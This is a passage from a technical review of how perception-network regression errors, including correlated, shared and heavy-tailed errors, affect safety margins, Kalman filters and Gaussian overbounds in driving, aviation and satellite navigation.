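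| Correlation between successive errors | Equivalent number of independent images | Actual standard deviation of the average | Failures of the 1-in-1,000 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 cm | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 34 | 1.7 cm | 3.6% |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 4.1 cm | 23% |
| 0.99 | 1.4 | 8.6 cm | 36% |

A correlation of 0.9 is not extreme. In the 2024 trial on a real landing approach, the correlation took about a second to fall to a third of its maximum. If the correlation fell geometrically, errors in consecutive images from a camera taking 40 images a second would have a correlation of about 0.97, and the margin would fail about a third of the time.

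A filter that tracks a moving car gives older images less weight, which reduces the effect of correlated errors but does not remove it. Suppose the car's offset drifts randomly and the filter's gain has settled at 0.1. With a camera standard deviation of 0.10 m, the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.032 m. If successive camera errors have a correlation of 0.9, the actual standard deviation is 0.074 m, and the margin meant to fail once in 1,000 images fails about once in 11. In all these examples, the Gaussian shape and the variance predicted for each image are correct.

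### Detecting correlated errors

A filter's innovation is the difference between a new measurement and the filter's prediction of it. If the filter's model is right, innovations average zero, have the variance the filter calculates, and are uncorrelated over time. A designer can check all three properties without knowing the true position.

The size of the innovations is misleading here. In the example with a gain of 0.1, the filter follows the persistent errors, so each new measurement agrees with the prediction more closely than the filter's model implies. The squared innovations, divided by their calculated variances, average 0.55 instead of 1. A designer who saw only this average might conclude that the camera is more accurate than its predicted variance implies and reduce that variance, which would make the filter even more overconfident.

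The correlation between successive innovations is 0.81 in this example, while for 100 independent innovations it would stay within about ±0.20 in 95% of cases. A wrong motion model can also produce correlated innovations, so the test can detect a problem but cannot identify its cause.

If the designer has reference positions, a normalised error test is more direct. It divides the square of the filter's actual error by the variance the filter reports. The average should be 1, but here it is 5.5. Only this test would reveal a constant bias, because the filter absorbs such a bias into its estimate and the innovations look normal.

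Many systems also use innovations to reject individual bad measurements. *KFNet* (2020), which works out a camera's position from video, discards estimates whose normalised innovations are too large. *TLIO* (2020), which tracks a person from the motion sensors in a headset, rejects those beyond the 99th percentile of the chi-squared distribution. Such a test can catch sudden errors but not ones that grow slowly. If the lane camera's error grows steadily to 0.50 m over five seconds, it shifts each innovation by only 0.025 m, a quarter of the innovation's expected standard deviation. Almost every measurement passes, and the filter's estimate follows the error.

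### Remedies

The simplest remedies are to use fewer images or to increase the filter's assumed measurement variance. A designer can also include the correlation in the filter by using a coloured-noise model. The table shows these remedies applied to the average of 100 images with a correlation of 0.9.

| Treatment | Reported standard deviation | Actual standard deviation | Failures of the 1-in-1,000 margin |
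|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all images as independent | 1.0 cm | 4.1 cm | 23% |
| Use every 10th image | 3.2 cm | 4.4 cm | 1.3% |
| Use every 20th image | 4.5 cm | 4.9 cm | 0.25% |
| Multiply the variance by 10 | 3.2 cm | 4.1 cm | 0.9% |
| Multiply the variance by 17.2 | 4.1 cm | 4.1 cm | 0.1% |
| Model the correlation exactly | 4.0 cm | 4.0 cm | 0.1% |

Discarding 90 of the 100 images barely affects accuracy, because those 90 contained little new information. Modelling the correlation also barely improves accuracy, but in this example it makes the filter's uncertainty estimate correct.

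*TLIO* multiplies its network's predicted covariance by 10 to compensate for correlation over time. The network estimates movement over one second, 20 times a second, so each estimate shares 95% of its input with the next. Examining the errors individually did not show that the scaling was necessary. Over 99% of about 60,000 test errors lay within three predicted standard deviations, and only 0.3% lay beyond the 99th percentile of the chi-squared distribution, so the predicted covariances were slightly conservative.

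Giving the network a longer stretch of past data made its individual estimates more accurate, but it also made their errors more correlated and did not improve the reconstructed paths. The filter performed best with frequent updates, so using fewer did not help. Designers should therefore test whether fewer updates help on their own system, particularly if the vehicle can move a lot between updates. If the rejection test also uses the inflated variance, it may accept errors up to about three times as large.

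Russell and Reale tested a coloured-noise model on KITTI driving recordings. Their network estimates how far a car moved and turned between successive images, and a Kalman filter combines these estimates with noisy motion-sensor data. They compared a standard filter with one that includes the time-correlated error in its state. The table gives the errors per pair of images.

| Measurement covariance | Turn, standard filter | Turn, time-correlated filter | Movement, standard filter | Movement, time-correlated filter |
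|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.239° | 0.233° | 0.147 m | 0.136 m |
| Predicted variances only | 0.205° | 0.188° | 0.163 m | 0.128 m |
| Predicted full covariance | 0.183° | 0.163° | 0.162 m | 0.129 m |
| Covariance trained through the filter | 0.171° | 0.155° | 0.138 m | 0.128 m |

Replacing the fixed covariance with one predicted for each image made the movement estimate about 10% worse in the standard filter but about 5% better in the time-correlated filter. A better description of individual errors can therefore make the estimate worse if the filter ignores how errors correlate over time.

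The last row shows a learned form of inflation. Russell and Reale trained the covariance to minimise the filter's final error, and the network learned to predict larger covariances for highly correlated measurements. These larger covariances no longer describe the error in one image, so a monitor that checks single images should not use them. They measured only accuracy, so the experiment does not show whether the filter's reported uncertainty was right.

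A designer can handle errors that drift very slowly by adding a bias state, which the filter estimates along with the position. The filter can separate the bias from the position only if it has another source of information that does not share the bias. Satellite positioning and an accurate map might provide that information, but a lane camera alone cannot.

*CoMET* (Sun, Huang and Cao, 2026) combines a car's detections with those of a roadside lidar. Errors in calibration and in the car's estimated position shift all the roadside detections by the same slowly changing amount, which a Kalman filter tracks as a bias state. Objects that both sensors detect reveal this shift, but 38% of the roadside messages contain no such objects. The filter carries its estimate through those messages, and the estimate's reported uncertainty grows until a shared object appears.

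When messages were 0.4 seconds old, estimating the shift from each message alone gave a typical error of 0.61 m, and the error exceeded 1 m in 9% of cases. The filter reduced these figures to 0.41 m and 2%. It improved detection less. Average precision rose from 63.2 to 66.6 with the filter, but estimating the shift from each message alone gave most of that gain. The errors came from calibration and positioning, not from a network's regression output, so the study is better evidence for the method than for how network errors behave.

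Sun and colleagues also found a fault in the reference data. The dataset's correction was exactly zero for 28% of the validation messages, nearly always because there was no shared object from which to estimate it. The official true positions of objects that only the roadside sensor could see use this zero correction, so a filter that estimates the shift correctly loses points on those messages.

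### Errors shared between outputs

Correlation between a network's outputs can hide errors in much the same way. Suppose a network locates the left and right lane markings, and software places the car relative to their midpoint. The software checks the result by comparing the distance between the markings with the known lane width. If the camera has turned slightly on its mount, both markings appear shifted in the same direction. The midpoint shifts just as far, but the measured width stays the same, so the check doesn't detect the error.

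| | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the car's offset | 0.071 m | 0.097 m |
| Standard deviation of the measured lane width | 0.141 m | 0.045 m |

If the designer assumes the errors are independent, the offset error exceeds its 1-in-1,000 margin about once in 80 images. The measured lane width also varies less than expected, so the check is even less likely to raise an alarm.

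The same thing happens in the runway monitor, with more dimensions. Let f be the vector of corner errors, each divided by its predicted standard deviation, and let the matrix H describe how the corners move when the aircraft's position or orientation changes slightly. After the software has fitted a position and orientation, the remaining misfit is

r = (I − H·H†)·f,

where I is the identity matrix and H† is the least-squares inverse of H. If the errors match the effect of some movement d, so that f = H·d, the misfit is zero and the estimate is wrong by exactly d. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues point out that a bound covering every possible fault would therefore be infinite, which is why their protection level does not cover an error shared by all the corners.

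A network can learn to predict the correlations between its outputs. Russell and Reale tested this on simulated video of moving objects, where a network estimated three-dimensional positions and a filter calculated speeds. Predicting the correlations between the three coordinates reduced the median speed error from 0.61 to 0.32 mm/s. Klushyn and colleagues assume that errors at different runway corners are uncorrelated, which may be another reason their estimates of aircraft position were less well calibrated than their estimates of the corners.

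Predicting the correlation corrects the margin, but the consistency check still cannot detect a shared error. To detect one in the lane example, the designer would need another source of information, such as a separate measurement of the camera's direction.

### How the controller changes the errors

If errors depend on the scene, their distribution depends on where the controller steers the vehicle. Suppose a lane network predicts a standard deviation of 0.10 m everywhere. This is correct near the centre of the lane, but the real value is 0.20 m near the edges, where the training data contain few images. If a human driver spends 1% of the test drives near the edges, the 1-in-1,000 margin fails about once in 620 images. If a controller that cuts corners spends 20% of its time there, the margin fails about once in 77 images with the same network on the same road.

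A perception error can make later errors larger by steering the car away from the centre, to positions where the images are less like those the network was trained on. Testing the network on recorded drives cannot reveal this feedback, because the network's errors do not change the path of the car in the recording.

A planner's choices can also favor large errors, even in familiar places. Suppose a planner measures five equally wide gaps in traffic, with independent Gaussian errors, and chooses the one that looks widest. This is the gap whose width is most overestimated. If the safety margin is set so that one measurement has a 1-in-1,000 chance of overestimating the width by more than the margin, the chance for the chosen gap is about 5 in 1,000, even though the network is perfectly calibrated across all five gaps.

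Some controllers avoid situations in which the network seems unreliable, or steer back to familiar ones. *ATOM-CBF* notes that these methods can fail if the vehicle cannot avoid unfamiliar conditions or reacts too late. Avoidance also changes the error distribution again, because it leaves the situations in which the network is confident, rightly or wrongly.

Klushyn and colleagues' tests on human joints show an effect of this kind. When they discarded the most uncertain joints, the Student-t distribution fitted for the small YOLO-NAS network matched the remaining errors less well. Its coverage gap rose from 0.0016 to 0.0049, which is still small.

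A designer should therefore collect the final test errors with the complete system running, including any rule for avoiding uncertain situations, and repeat the test after a substantial change to the controller.

### Fog and other unfamiliar conditions

Weather can change the errors even if the controller stays the same. The fog on the approach to Charlotte airport differed from the conditions in the training data of Klushyn and colleagues' network, and the covariances the network predicted there did not consistently reflect its failures. Klushyn and colleagues recommend adding a measure of the network's epistemic uncertainty under new conditions, a check for unfamiliar images, or an integrity check in the navigation system. The fog sequence does not show how often such failures occur. But fog can last for a whole approach, so errors in successive images may well persist, and a filter's estimated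 uncertainty would shrink as it averaged them.

Russell and Reale ran a small controlled test by randomly changing the colours in their simulated video. Replacing a fixed covariance with the predicted one reduced the mean speed error from 2.00 to 1.36 mm/s on the original video, but only from 2.14 to 1.87 mm/s on the altered video. Adding an estimate of model uncertainty, based on the spread of repeated randomised runs, brought the error on the altered video down to 1.56 mm/s, close to the 1.46 mm/s they achieved by retraining the covariance on altered images. However, a change of colour is much milder than fog that hides part of a runway.

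In 2023, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön tested regression uncertainty on a much larger scale, using eight image datasets with different changes in conditions. The methods were well calibrated when conditions stayed the same, but became highly overconfident on many of the datasets when conditions changed. Good calibration on familiar images is therefore weak evidence that a method will be well calibrated when conditions change.

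### Margins that grow with unfamiliarity

*ATOM-CBF* (2025) enlarges the safety margin when the network's input looks unfamiliar, using a score u(x) that should be low for familiar inputs and high for others. One version computes the score from the disagreement within an ensemble. The other, SCOD, needs only one network. It measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the network's weights and compares this with its sensitivity on training data.

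Before operation, the designer calculates the largest ratio of error to score on a set of familiar inputs,

φ = max |error| / u,

leaving out inputs with unusually high or low scores. During operation, the assumed error bound for each estimated quantity is φ·u(x). If the score rises to five times its usual value, so does the bound. A control barrier function then uses this bound to restrict the vehicle's commands.

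In the first test, a simulated small racing car had to drive past an obstacle using lidar. Its network was trained on circles with a radius of 0.1 to 0.5 m, but the test used squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs with each controller.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
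| *ATOM-CBF* with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| *ATOM-CBF* with an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

In the second test, a simulated four-legged robot used a camera to avoid an obstacle. The standard controller collided in 2% of runs with a familiar obstacle in clear conditions, and in 97% with an unfamiliar one in simulated fog. Neither version of *ATOM-CBF* collided in 100 foggy runs, so the collision rate is below 3% with 95% confidence, compared with 0.3% for the racing car. The robot had no goal to reach, so the test does not measure how much the extra caution would hinder it.

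The error bounds were often wrong. With SCOD, the true distance to the obstacle lay within the bound only 21% of the time, and the true direction 54% of the time. The car still avoided every collision, perhaps because its controller kept it from ever pointing at the obstacle, but its safety did not come from a valid error bound. With the ensemble, the true distance lay within the bound 70% of the time and the true direction nearly 100% of the time, but the car usually got stuck.

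The result also depended on how many unusual inputs the designer left out when calculating φ. When nearly all of them were included, the SCOD version reached the goal in only 28% of runs. The method does not guarantee that errors on unfamiliar inputs stay proportional to the score, because the designer measures that proportion on familiar inputs.

### Acting on the riskiest plausible state

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, leave the perception network and controller unchanged and correct the state estimate before the controller receives it. They record the network's estimates alongside the true states in many weather conditions, then use these records to train a second network that takes an estimate and returns a set of true states that could have produced it. During operation, the software picks the riskiest state in the set, such as the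 one closest to the car in front, and the controller acts as if that state were true.

The proof shows that the vehicle stays safe if the set always contains the true state, a command that is safe for a riskier state is also safe for a less risky one, and the controller is safe when it knows the true state. None of these conditions requires Gaussian errors, but the guarantee depends on the set being large enough to always contain the true state.

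They tested the method in a driving simulator on lane keeping and following another car. Three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With the true states, the car completed all of them safely. With the perception networks, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios and left its lane or hit the other car in the remaining 45. The correction made 33 of these safe. In the other 12, the true state had fallen outside the predicted set. Completion took 2.8% longer on average than with the true states.

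On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. That rate is far too low for the proof to apply to a whole drive, so the 33 successes show that many misses were harmless, not that the guarantee held.

How well the correction worked depended heavily on the controller. Each controller had 15 unsafe scenarios, with the same roads and weather. The correction made 6 of them safe for the first controller, 12 for the second and all 15 for the third. The controllers may have steered the car into different states, or some may have tolerated errors better. In either case, testing the correction with one controller would not have reliably predicted how well it worked with another.

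Miao and colleagues collected their training data with a safe controller, so dangerous states may have been scarce. The second network also receives only the estimate, not the image, so the set it returns for a given estimate has to be wide enough for both sunshine and fog. Because the training data covered 20 weather conditions, the experiment mainly tests whether the method corrects errors in known bad weather. A designer would still need another safeguard for conditions absent from the data.

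## Using heavier-tailed models or a deliberately conservative Gaussian

Even in familiar conditions, a Gaussian may have the wrong shape for a network's errors. A designer who still wants a formula for the margin can use a distribution that fits better, or keep a Gaussian and make it wide enough to cover the real tails. The better-fitting distribution describes each error more accurately, but a wide Gaussian is much easier to use in a filter that adds many errors together.

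The table gives the safety margin under four distributions, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10 m. The mixture is a Gaussian that is three times as wide on 10% of images as on the other 90%.

| Permitted violation probability | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 m | 0.28 m | 0.26 m | 0.29 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 m | 0.44 m | 0.46 m | 0.52 m |
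| 1 in 100,000 | 0.43 m | 0.77 m | 1.20 m | 0.83 m |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.52 m | 1.09 m | 3.05 m | 1.06 m |

The three heavier-tailed distributions give similar margins at a probability of 1 in 1,000, but at 1 in 10 million the Student-t margin is nearly three times the other two. It is also far more than the 1.10 m on each side of the camera-guided car.

### Fitting a Student-t distribution

A Student-t distribution has a scale s, which sets its width, and degrees of freedom ν, which set the weight of its tails. Klushyn and colleagues take s = τσ, where σ comes from the network, and choose τ and ν for each type of joint on held-out images. For a single error e, the negative log-likelihood to minimise is

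L = ln s + ((ν + 1)/2) · ln(1 + e²/(νs²)) + c(ν),

where c(ν) depends only on ν. The margin is then s multiplied by the Student-t quantile. With 5 degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 0.10 m, the scale is 0.077 m and the 1-in-1,000 quantile is 5.89, which gives 0.46 m.

The scale s of a Student-t distribution is smaller than its standard deviation, which is s·√(ν/(ν − 2)) and is finite only when the degrees of freedom ν exceed 2. With 5 degrees of freedom, a designer who gave s to a Kalman filter as the standard deviation would understate the variance by 40%.

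The logarithm in the loss makes the scale resistant to outliers. When the designer rescaled a Gaussian, one error of 30 predicted standard deviations among 1,000 ordinary ones widened every margin by 38%. The same error increases the Student-t scale by about 0.4% if ν is held at 5. If the designer also fits ν, the outlier lowers it, so the margins for very small risks still grow.

Those margins are uncertain even when the model is right. Suppose 1,000 independent held-out errors follow a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. By the usual large-sample approximation, the fitted ν will lie between about 3.5 and 6.5 in 95% of cases. The 1-in-1,000 margin will lie between 0.37 m and 0.56 m, but the 1-in-10-million margin could be anywhere from 1.5 m to 6.4 m. With 10,000 errors, the 1-in-10-million range narrows to 2.4–3.9 m. Both 1-in-10-million ranges also assume that the tail keeps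 its Student-t shape far beyond the largest measured error.

### Laplace distributions, mixtures and flows

A Laplace distribution needs only a standard deviation, and its margin has a simple formula:

margin = (σ/√2) · ln(1/(2δ)).

The Laplace model suits errors with a sharp peak and moderately heavy tails. From 1,000 independent errors, a designer can estimate its width to within about 6%. This precision is misleading because the model assumes how heavy the tail is instead of estimating it from the data. If the errors follow a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the Laplace margin at a probability of 1 in 10 million is about a third of what it should be.

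A mixture can represent errors with several peaks, such as those of a network that sometimes confuses two edges. If component i has weight wᵢ, mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the margin m is the solution of

Σ wᵢ · [1 − Φ((m − μᵢ)/σᵢ)] = δ.

There is no formula for m, but the left side falls steadily as m grows, so software can find m by trial and error in a few dozen steps.

Gupta and Gao (2021) compute protection levels this way in *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization*. Their network compares a camera image with a lidar map as it would appear from the car's estimated position, and outputs the error in that position and its covariance. They run the network for many randomly shifted positions near the estimate. After correction for the known shifts, the runs should agree, but they disagree where the network is unreliable or where the surroundings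 repeat, as with rows of identical windows. Each run contributes one Gaussian to the mixture. Gupta and Gao report that the protection levels reliably bounded the position error in tests on real urban data.

The weights in this mixture are a design choice, not measured frequencies. Gupta and Gao reduce a run's weight exponentially with its distance from the median, measured in units of the median distance. Suppose 19 of 20 runs scatter normally around one position, and the last lies ten median distances away. That run gets a weight of about 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 20, so it has almost no effect on a margin for a risk of 1 in 1,000, even though it might be the only correct run.

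When a designer fits a mixture to measured errors instead, the rare component is the hardest to estimate. If a network confuses two edges in one of every 1,000 images on average, 1,000 independent error measurements have a 37% chance of containing no such case.

The YOLO26 networks that locate human joints include a normalising flow, a network that turns a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, into a more complicated one through a series of reversible steps. Klushyn and colleagues rescaled the flow's uncertainties on held-out data and compared them with their own. For the large network, the flow's average coverage gap was 0.016, compared with 0.066 for a Gaussian and 0.004 for a Student-t. But its ENCE was 0.32, while the other two were below 0.08. The flow described the shape of the errors fairly well but was poor at distinguishing easy joints from hard ones, perhaps partly because all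 the joints share a single flow, so only the horizontal and vertical scales change from joint to joint.

For one quantity, the controller can find a flow's quantile by passing the Gaussian quantile through the same steps. For several quantities, it has to integrate numerically or draw samples, and getting 100 samples beyond a 1-in-10-million margin takes about a billion draws. A flow may also lack heavy tails. If every step stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, a Gaussian input gives tails that some wider Gaussian can cover. A flow has many parameters and few extreme errors to learn them from, so a designer should refit it on resampled runs and check how much the margin changes.

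All these models are awkward to use when errors must be added together. The sum of two independent Student-t errors does not follow a Student-t distribution. If each error follows a two-component mixture, the sum of two errors has four components, and the sum over one second of video at 40 images a second has about a trillion. The designer must either approximate the sum or return to a single Gaussian.

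### Gaussians that cover the real tails

An overbound is a distribution that gives large errors at least as much probability as they really have. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the error and G that of the bound. The condition is

G(x) ≥ F(x) for x < 0, and G(x) ≤ F(x) for x ≥ 0.

An overbound has at least as much probability as the error beyond any distance to the left or right. Engineers developed overbounds for satellite navigation, where a receiver's position error is a weighted sum of the errors in its distances to many satellites. The error in an aircraft position calculated from runway corners is also approximately a weighted sum, as is the error in a Kalman filter's estimate.

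Adding distributions gives much smaller margins than adding error limits, as Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation*. Suppose a system averages ten errors, each bounded by a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, and permits a risk of 1 in 1,000. Dividing the risk equally among the errors gives each a limit of 0.37 m, so the limit on the average is also 0.37 m. If the errors are independent and the bound still holds when they are added, the average is bounded by a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.032 m, and its limit is 0.10 m.

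A Gaussian that overbounds each error may not overbound their sum. Suppose a lane network is exactly right on 60% of images and 5 cm off towards the marking on the other 40%. A zero-mean Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.20 m bounds each error, because it assigns a 40% probability to errors above 5 cm. Averaging 400 independent errors reduces the Gaussian's standard deviation to 1 cm but leaves the mean error at 2 cm. The average is therefore almost certain to exceed 1.5 cm, while the Gaussian bound puts the chance at 1 in 15.

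DeCleene proved in 2000 that the bound still holds for a weighted sum of errors if the errors are independent and the errors and the bound all have symmetric, single-peaked distributions centred on zero. If the errors have bounding standard deviations σᵢ and fixed weights aᵢ, their sum has a Gaussian overbound with variance Σ aᵢ²σᵢ². A designer can therefore use the bounding variances in a Kalman filter's ordinary formulas, as long as the errors in the motion model also have bounds.

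### Finding the smallest bounding Gaussian

In the symmetric method, the designer looks for the smallest standard deviation that satisfies the overbound condition. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 on 90% of images and 3 on the other 10%, and the network cannot tell the two groups apart. The probability of an error above x is

T(x) = 0.9·[1 − Φ(x)] + 0.1·[1 − Φ(x/3)].

A Gaussian with standard deviation σ has at least this much probability above x if

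σ ≥ x / Φ⁻¹(1 − T(x)).

The smallest bounding σ is the largest value of the right-hand side over all positive x. The right-hand side is 1.09 at x = 1, 1.42 at x = 3 and 2.11 at x = 6, and it keeps rising towards 3. Far enough out, nearly all errors come from the wide group, and this group's one-tenth share of the images matters less and less compared with the exponential fall of the tail. A Gaussian that bounds the mixture at every level therefore needs a standard deviation of 3, although the errors' own standard deviation is only 1.34.

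The designer can use a smaller value by bounding the tail only down to the required risk.

| Bound holds down to | Smallest bounding σ | Margin at that risk | Margin with σ = 1.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.66 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.26 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.62 | 11.2 | 5.7 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2.74 | 14.3 | 7.0 |
| Every level | 3.00 | | |

The last column uses a Gaussian with the right variance. For a risk of 1 in 10 million, it gives a margin of 7.0, but these errors exceed that margin once in 1,000 images.

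A bound is also unsafe when used for probabilities smaller than those it covers. The Gaussian with σ = 1.66 covers the mixture only down to a probability of 1 in 100. If the designer uses it to set a margin meant to fail once in 1,000 images, the margin fails about once in 230. A margin meant to fail once in 10 million images fails about once in 4,900.

### Tails that no Gaussian can bound

If errors follow a Student-t distribution, the required σ grows without limit as the tail probability shrinks, because the Gaussian tail eventually drops below the Student-t tail however large σ is. For errors with 5 degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 0.10 m, the smallest bounding σ is 0.15 m down to a tail probability of 1 in 1,000, 0.28 m down to 1 in 100,000, 0.59 m down to 1 in 10 million and 1.28 m down to 1 in a billion.

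For a single error, the Gaussian only has to bound the tail down to the required risk, provided the designer knows the tail that far out. A sum of errors needs more, because any one of them could fall in the part of the tail that the Gaussian does not bound. Suppose the bound holds for errors up to size L, and each error exceeds L in either direction with probability η. The sum of n errors can exceed its margin only if at least one error is larger than L, or if all of them are within L but still add up to too much. The total risk is therefore at most the Gaussian risk plus n·η.

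If a designer combines 100 errors, permits a total risk of 1 in 10 million and reserves half of it for errors beyond L, then η can be at most 1 in 2 billion. For the Student-t errors, this limit raises the bounding standard deviation from 0.59 m to about 1.6 m. If that is too large to be useful, the designer can count the largest errors as faults and give them a separate share of the risk.

### Biased and asymmetric errors

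Rife's paired method replaces the single bound with two Gaussians, one shifted left by b and one shifted right by b. Their cumulative distribution functions must satisfy

G_left(x) ≥ F(x) ≥ G_right(x) for every x.

The second inequality makes it possible to match every error with a value from the right-hand Gaussian that is at least as large. Sums of matched values keep the same order, so this bound survives the addition of independent errors whatever the shape of their distribution. For a weighted sum, the margin is

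Σ |aᵢ|bᵢ + k·√(Σ aᵢ²σᵢ²),

where k is the Gaussian quantile. Averaging 100 similar errors divides the second term by ten but leaves the first unchanged, as it should for a bias.

The paired condition is strict because the right-hand Gaussian must produce large positive errors more often than the network does, and large negative ones less often. A Gaussian wide enough for the first requirement usually fails the second unless the designer shifts it far to the right. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of satellite errors from Hong Kong whose mean was only −2 cm, but whose paired Gaussians needed a shift of 5 m.

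No Gaussian can meet the condition exactly with measured data, because a Gaussian always has some probability below the smallest measured error, where the data have none. Designers therefore allow a small excess mass ε, which lets the real tail probability be up to 1 + ε times the bound's. For a sum of n errors, the factor becomes (1 + ε)ⁿ. With Liu and colleagues' value of 0.0025, this is 1.03 for ten errors but 12 for 1,000, so the excess matters for a filter that combines many images.

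Blanch's 2018 two-step method first finds a symmetric, single-peaked distribution on each side that meets the paired condition, with some excess mass. It then bounds each of these with a Gaussian around the same centre, using the symmetric method. This often reduces the shift because the Gaussian itself no longer has to satisfy the strict condition on both sides, but each step can add some unnecessary width. On the Hong Kong data, the two-step bound had a shift of 4.5 m and a standard deviation of 3.54 m, compared with 5 m and 1.71 m for the paired Gaussians.

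### A sharper core with Gaussian tails

A Gaussian wide enough for rare errors is far too wide for ordinary ones. Li and colleagues use a Cauchy distribution for the ordinary errors instead. Its cumulative distribution function is

½ + (1/π)·arctan(x/λ),

where λ sets the width. It has a sharp peak, and its tails are so heavy that it can cover the errors with a small λ. Li and colleagues find the smallest Cauchy bound and the smallest Gaussian bound, then use whichever is tighter at each point. This is the Cauchy bound near the centre and the Gaussian one in the tails. For symmetric errors they join the two with a straight segment, because a direct switch would give the density a second peak and DeCleene's proof would no longer apply.

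They tested the symmetric version on simulated satellite errors with a standard deviation of 1 m in 90% of cases and 10 m in the rest. At an integrity risk of 1 in a billion, the vertical protection levels were on average 15% lower than with the Gaussian overbound, and 7% to 26% lower at individual times.

The bounding Gaussian has a standard deviation of 8.72 m. Under the method used above for the mixture of 1 and 3, it covers the errors only down to a probability of about 1 in 100,000. Covering a single error down to 1 in a billion requires a standard deviation of 9.36 m, and covering it at every probability level requires 10 m. Both compared bounds share this Gaussian tail, so the 15% may well hold after a correction, but the protection levels are based on a bound that is too narrow in the far tail.

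For asymmetric errors, Li and colleagues used the Hong Kong data, an hour of measurements from June 2024. The 4,562 errors came from satellites low in the sky, whose signals often reflect off buildings. The new protection levels were on average 21% lower than those of an older bound with a Gaussian core and flared tails, and more than 47% lower than those of the two-step method. All three methods covered every measured position error, up to the largest, 2.89 m.

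Part of the gain over the two-step method probably comes from the paired Gaussian in the new bound. For a single error at this risk, the paired Gaussian alone gives a limit of 15.4 m, 41% below the two-step Gaussian's 26.1 m. Li and colleagues did not test the paired Gaussian separately. Even if the 4,562 errors are independent, they can support a failure rate no lower than about 1 in 1,500, so the claim at 1 in a billion depends on the assumed Gaussian tail.

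The combined bound is no longer Gaussian, so the designer has to add errors numerically. Yan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises*, measured the computing time for a similar bound. Its core comes from the narrow part of a fitted two-Gaussian mixture and its tails from the wide part. Their fault test took up to half a second per update on a laptop, and a standard test took about four times as long. A camera running at 40 images a second leaves 0.025 seconds per image. Rounding errors also occasionally made two mathematically equivalent tests disagree.

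Yan and colleagues' results also show why a tight bound is worth some effort, since a monitor with too wide a bound misses faults. When a GPS satellite's clock began to drift in January 2023, the monitor with the tighter bound raised its first alarm after 30 seconds. The monitor with a Gaussian overbound took nine and a half minutes, and after that it still missed the fault most of the time.

### Learning a bound for each situation

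These methods produce one bound for a whole set of errors. Liu and colleagues instead train a network to output a separate bound for each situation, using inputs such as a satellite's elevation and signal strength. The network learns 100 quantiles of the error distribution and a shifted Gaussian on each side. The construction makes each Gaussian satisfy the paired condition at every learned quantile, with a small excess mass, and an extra loss term penalises bounds that are wider than necessary. Liu and colleagues train five such networks and use the most conservative bound on each side.

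They tested the method on three kinds of satellite navigation error, with a risk of 1 in 1,000. The last column gives the reduction in the distance between the lower and upper protection levels.

| Source of error | Compared with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Water vapour, one station over a year | Two-step Gaussian | 6% |
| Reflections in city streets | Two-step Gaussian | 83% |
| Ionosphere during magnetic storms, over 3 million errors | Standard method for satellite corrections | 70% |

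The 83% overstates the benefit of the training method, because the two-step bound did not adapt to the situation and had to be wide enough for the worst streets everywhere. The ionosphere comparison is fairer, since the standard method also adapts to the situation and the 70% comes from a network with the same two inputs. The water vapour errors were already nearly Gaussian, so there was little room for improvement. The water vapour figure comes from a version that applies the condition only in the tails, which suits symmetric errors.

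The guarantee does not cover the 0.1% probability used for the protection levels, because it stops at the lowest of the 100 evenly spaced quantile levels, which is near 1%. Liu and colleagues prove that the bound also holds between the levels if the error distribution is continuous, its quantiles change no faster than a known rate, and the bound has enough margin at each level. In a simulation with a known error distribution, the full method's bound held throughout the tail, but without the extra weight on the outer quantiles, it failed at probabilities below 1 in a million.

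### Overbounds for perception networks

A designer can apply the symmetric method to a perception regressor by finding the narrowest Gaussian that bounds the standardised errors, then multiplying every predicted standard deviation by that Gaussian's standard deviation. This resembles ordinary rescaling, except that the factor depends on the tail of the errors rather than their variance. The bound holds in a filter only if several conditions from satellite navigation also hold for perception.

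The most doubtful assumption Li and colleagues make is that errors in different measurements are independent. This is reasonable for satellites in different parts of the sky but not for successive video frames. If the ten errors in the earlier average might depend on one another in any way, the designer has to go back from 0.10 m to 0.37 m.

The bound must also hold in each situation, not just over the whole test set. If a margin fails at a rate δ overall, it can fail at a rate of up to δ/w in conditions that make up a share w of the data. For example, a margin that fails on 1 in 1,000 images overall could fail on 1 in 10 images of rainy nights if those are 1% of the test set. Yan and colleagues fit a separate bound for every 5 degrees of satellite elevation. A designer could do the same for distance, lighting and weather, or train a network as Liu and colleagues do.

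Satellite overbounds describe fault-free errors, and separate monitors handle faults. Perception networks have no such clear division between ordinary errors and faults. If a network confuses two edges and its errors have two peaks as a result, the symmetric method does not apply. The designer must then either use a paired or two-step bound or classify such mistakes as faults.

The theory also applies only to weighted sums, so a designer who bounds pixel errors needs an extra allowance for the nonlinear conversion to metres. Retraining a network changes its errors, so the designer must remeasure the tail and refit the bound after every update.

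## Bounding errors without assuming a distribution

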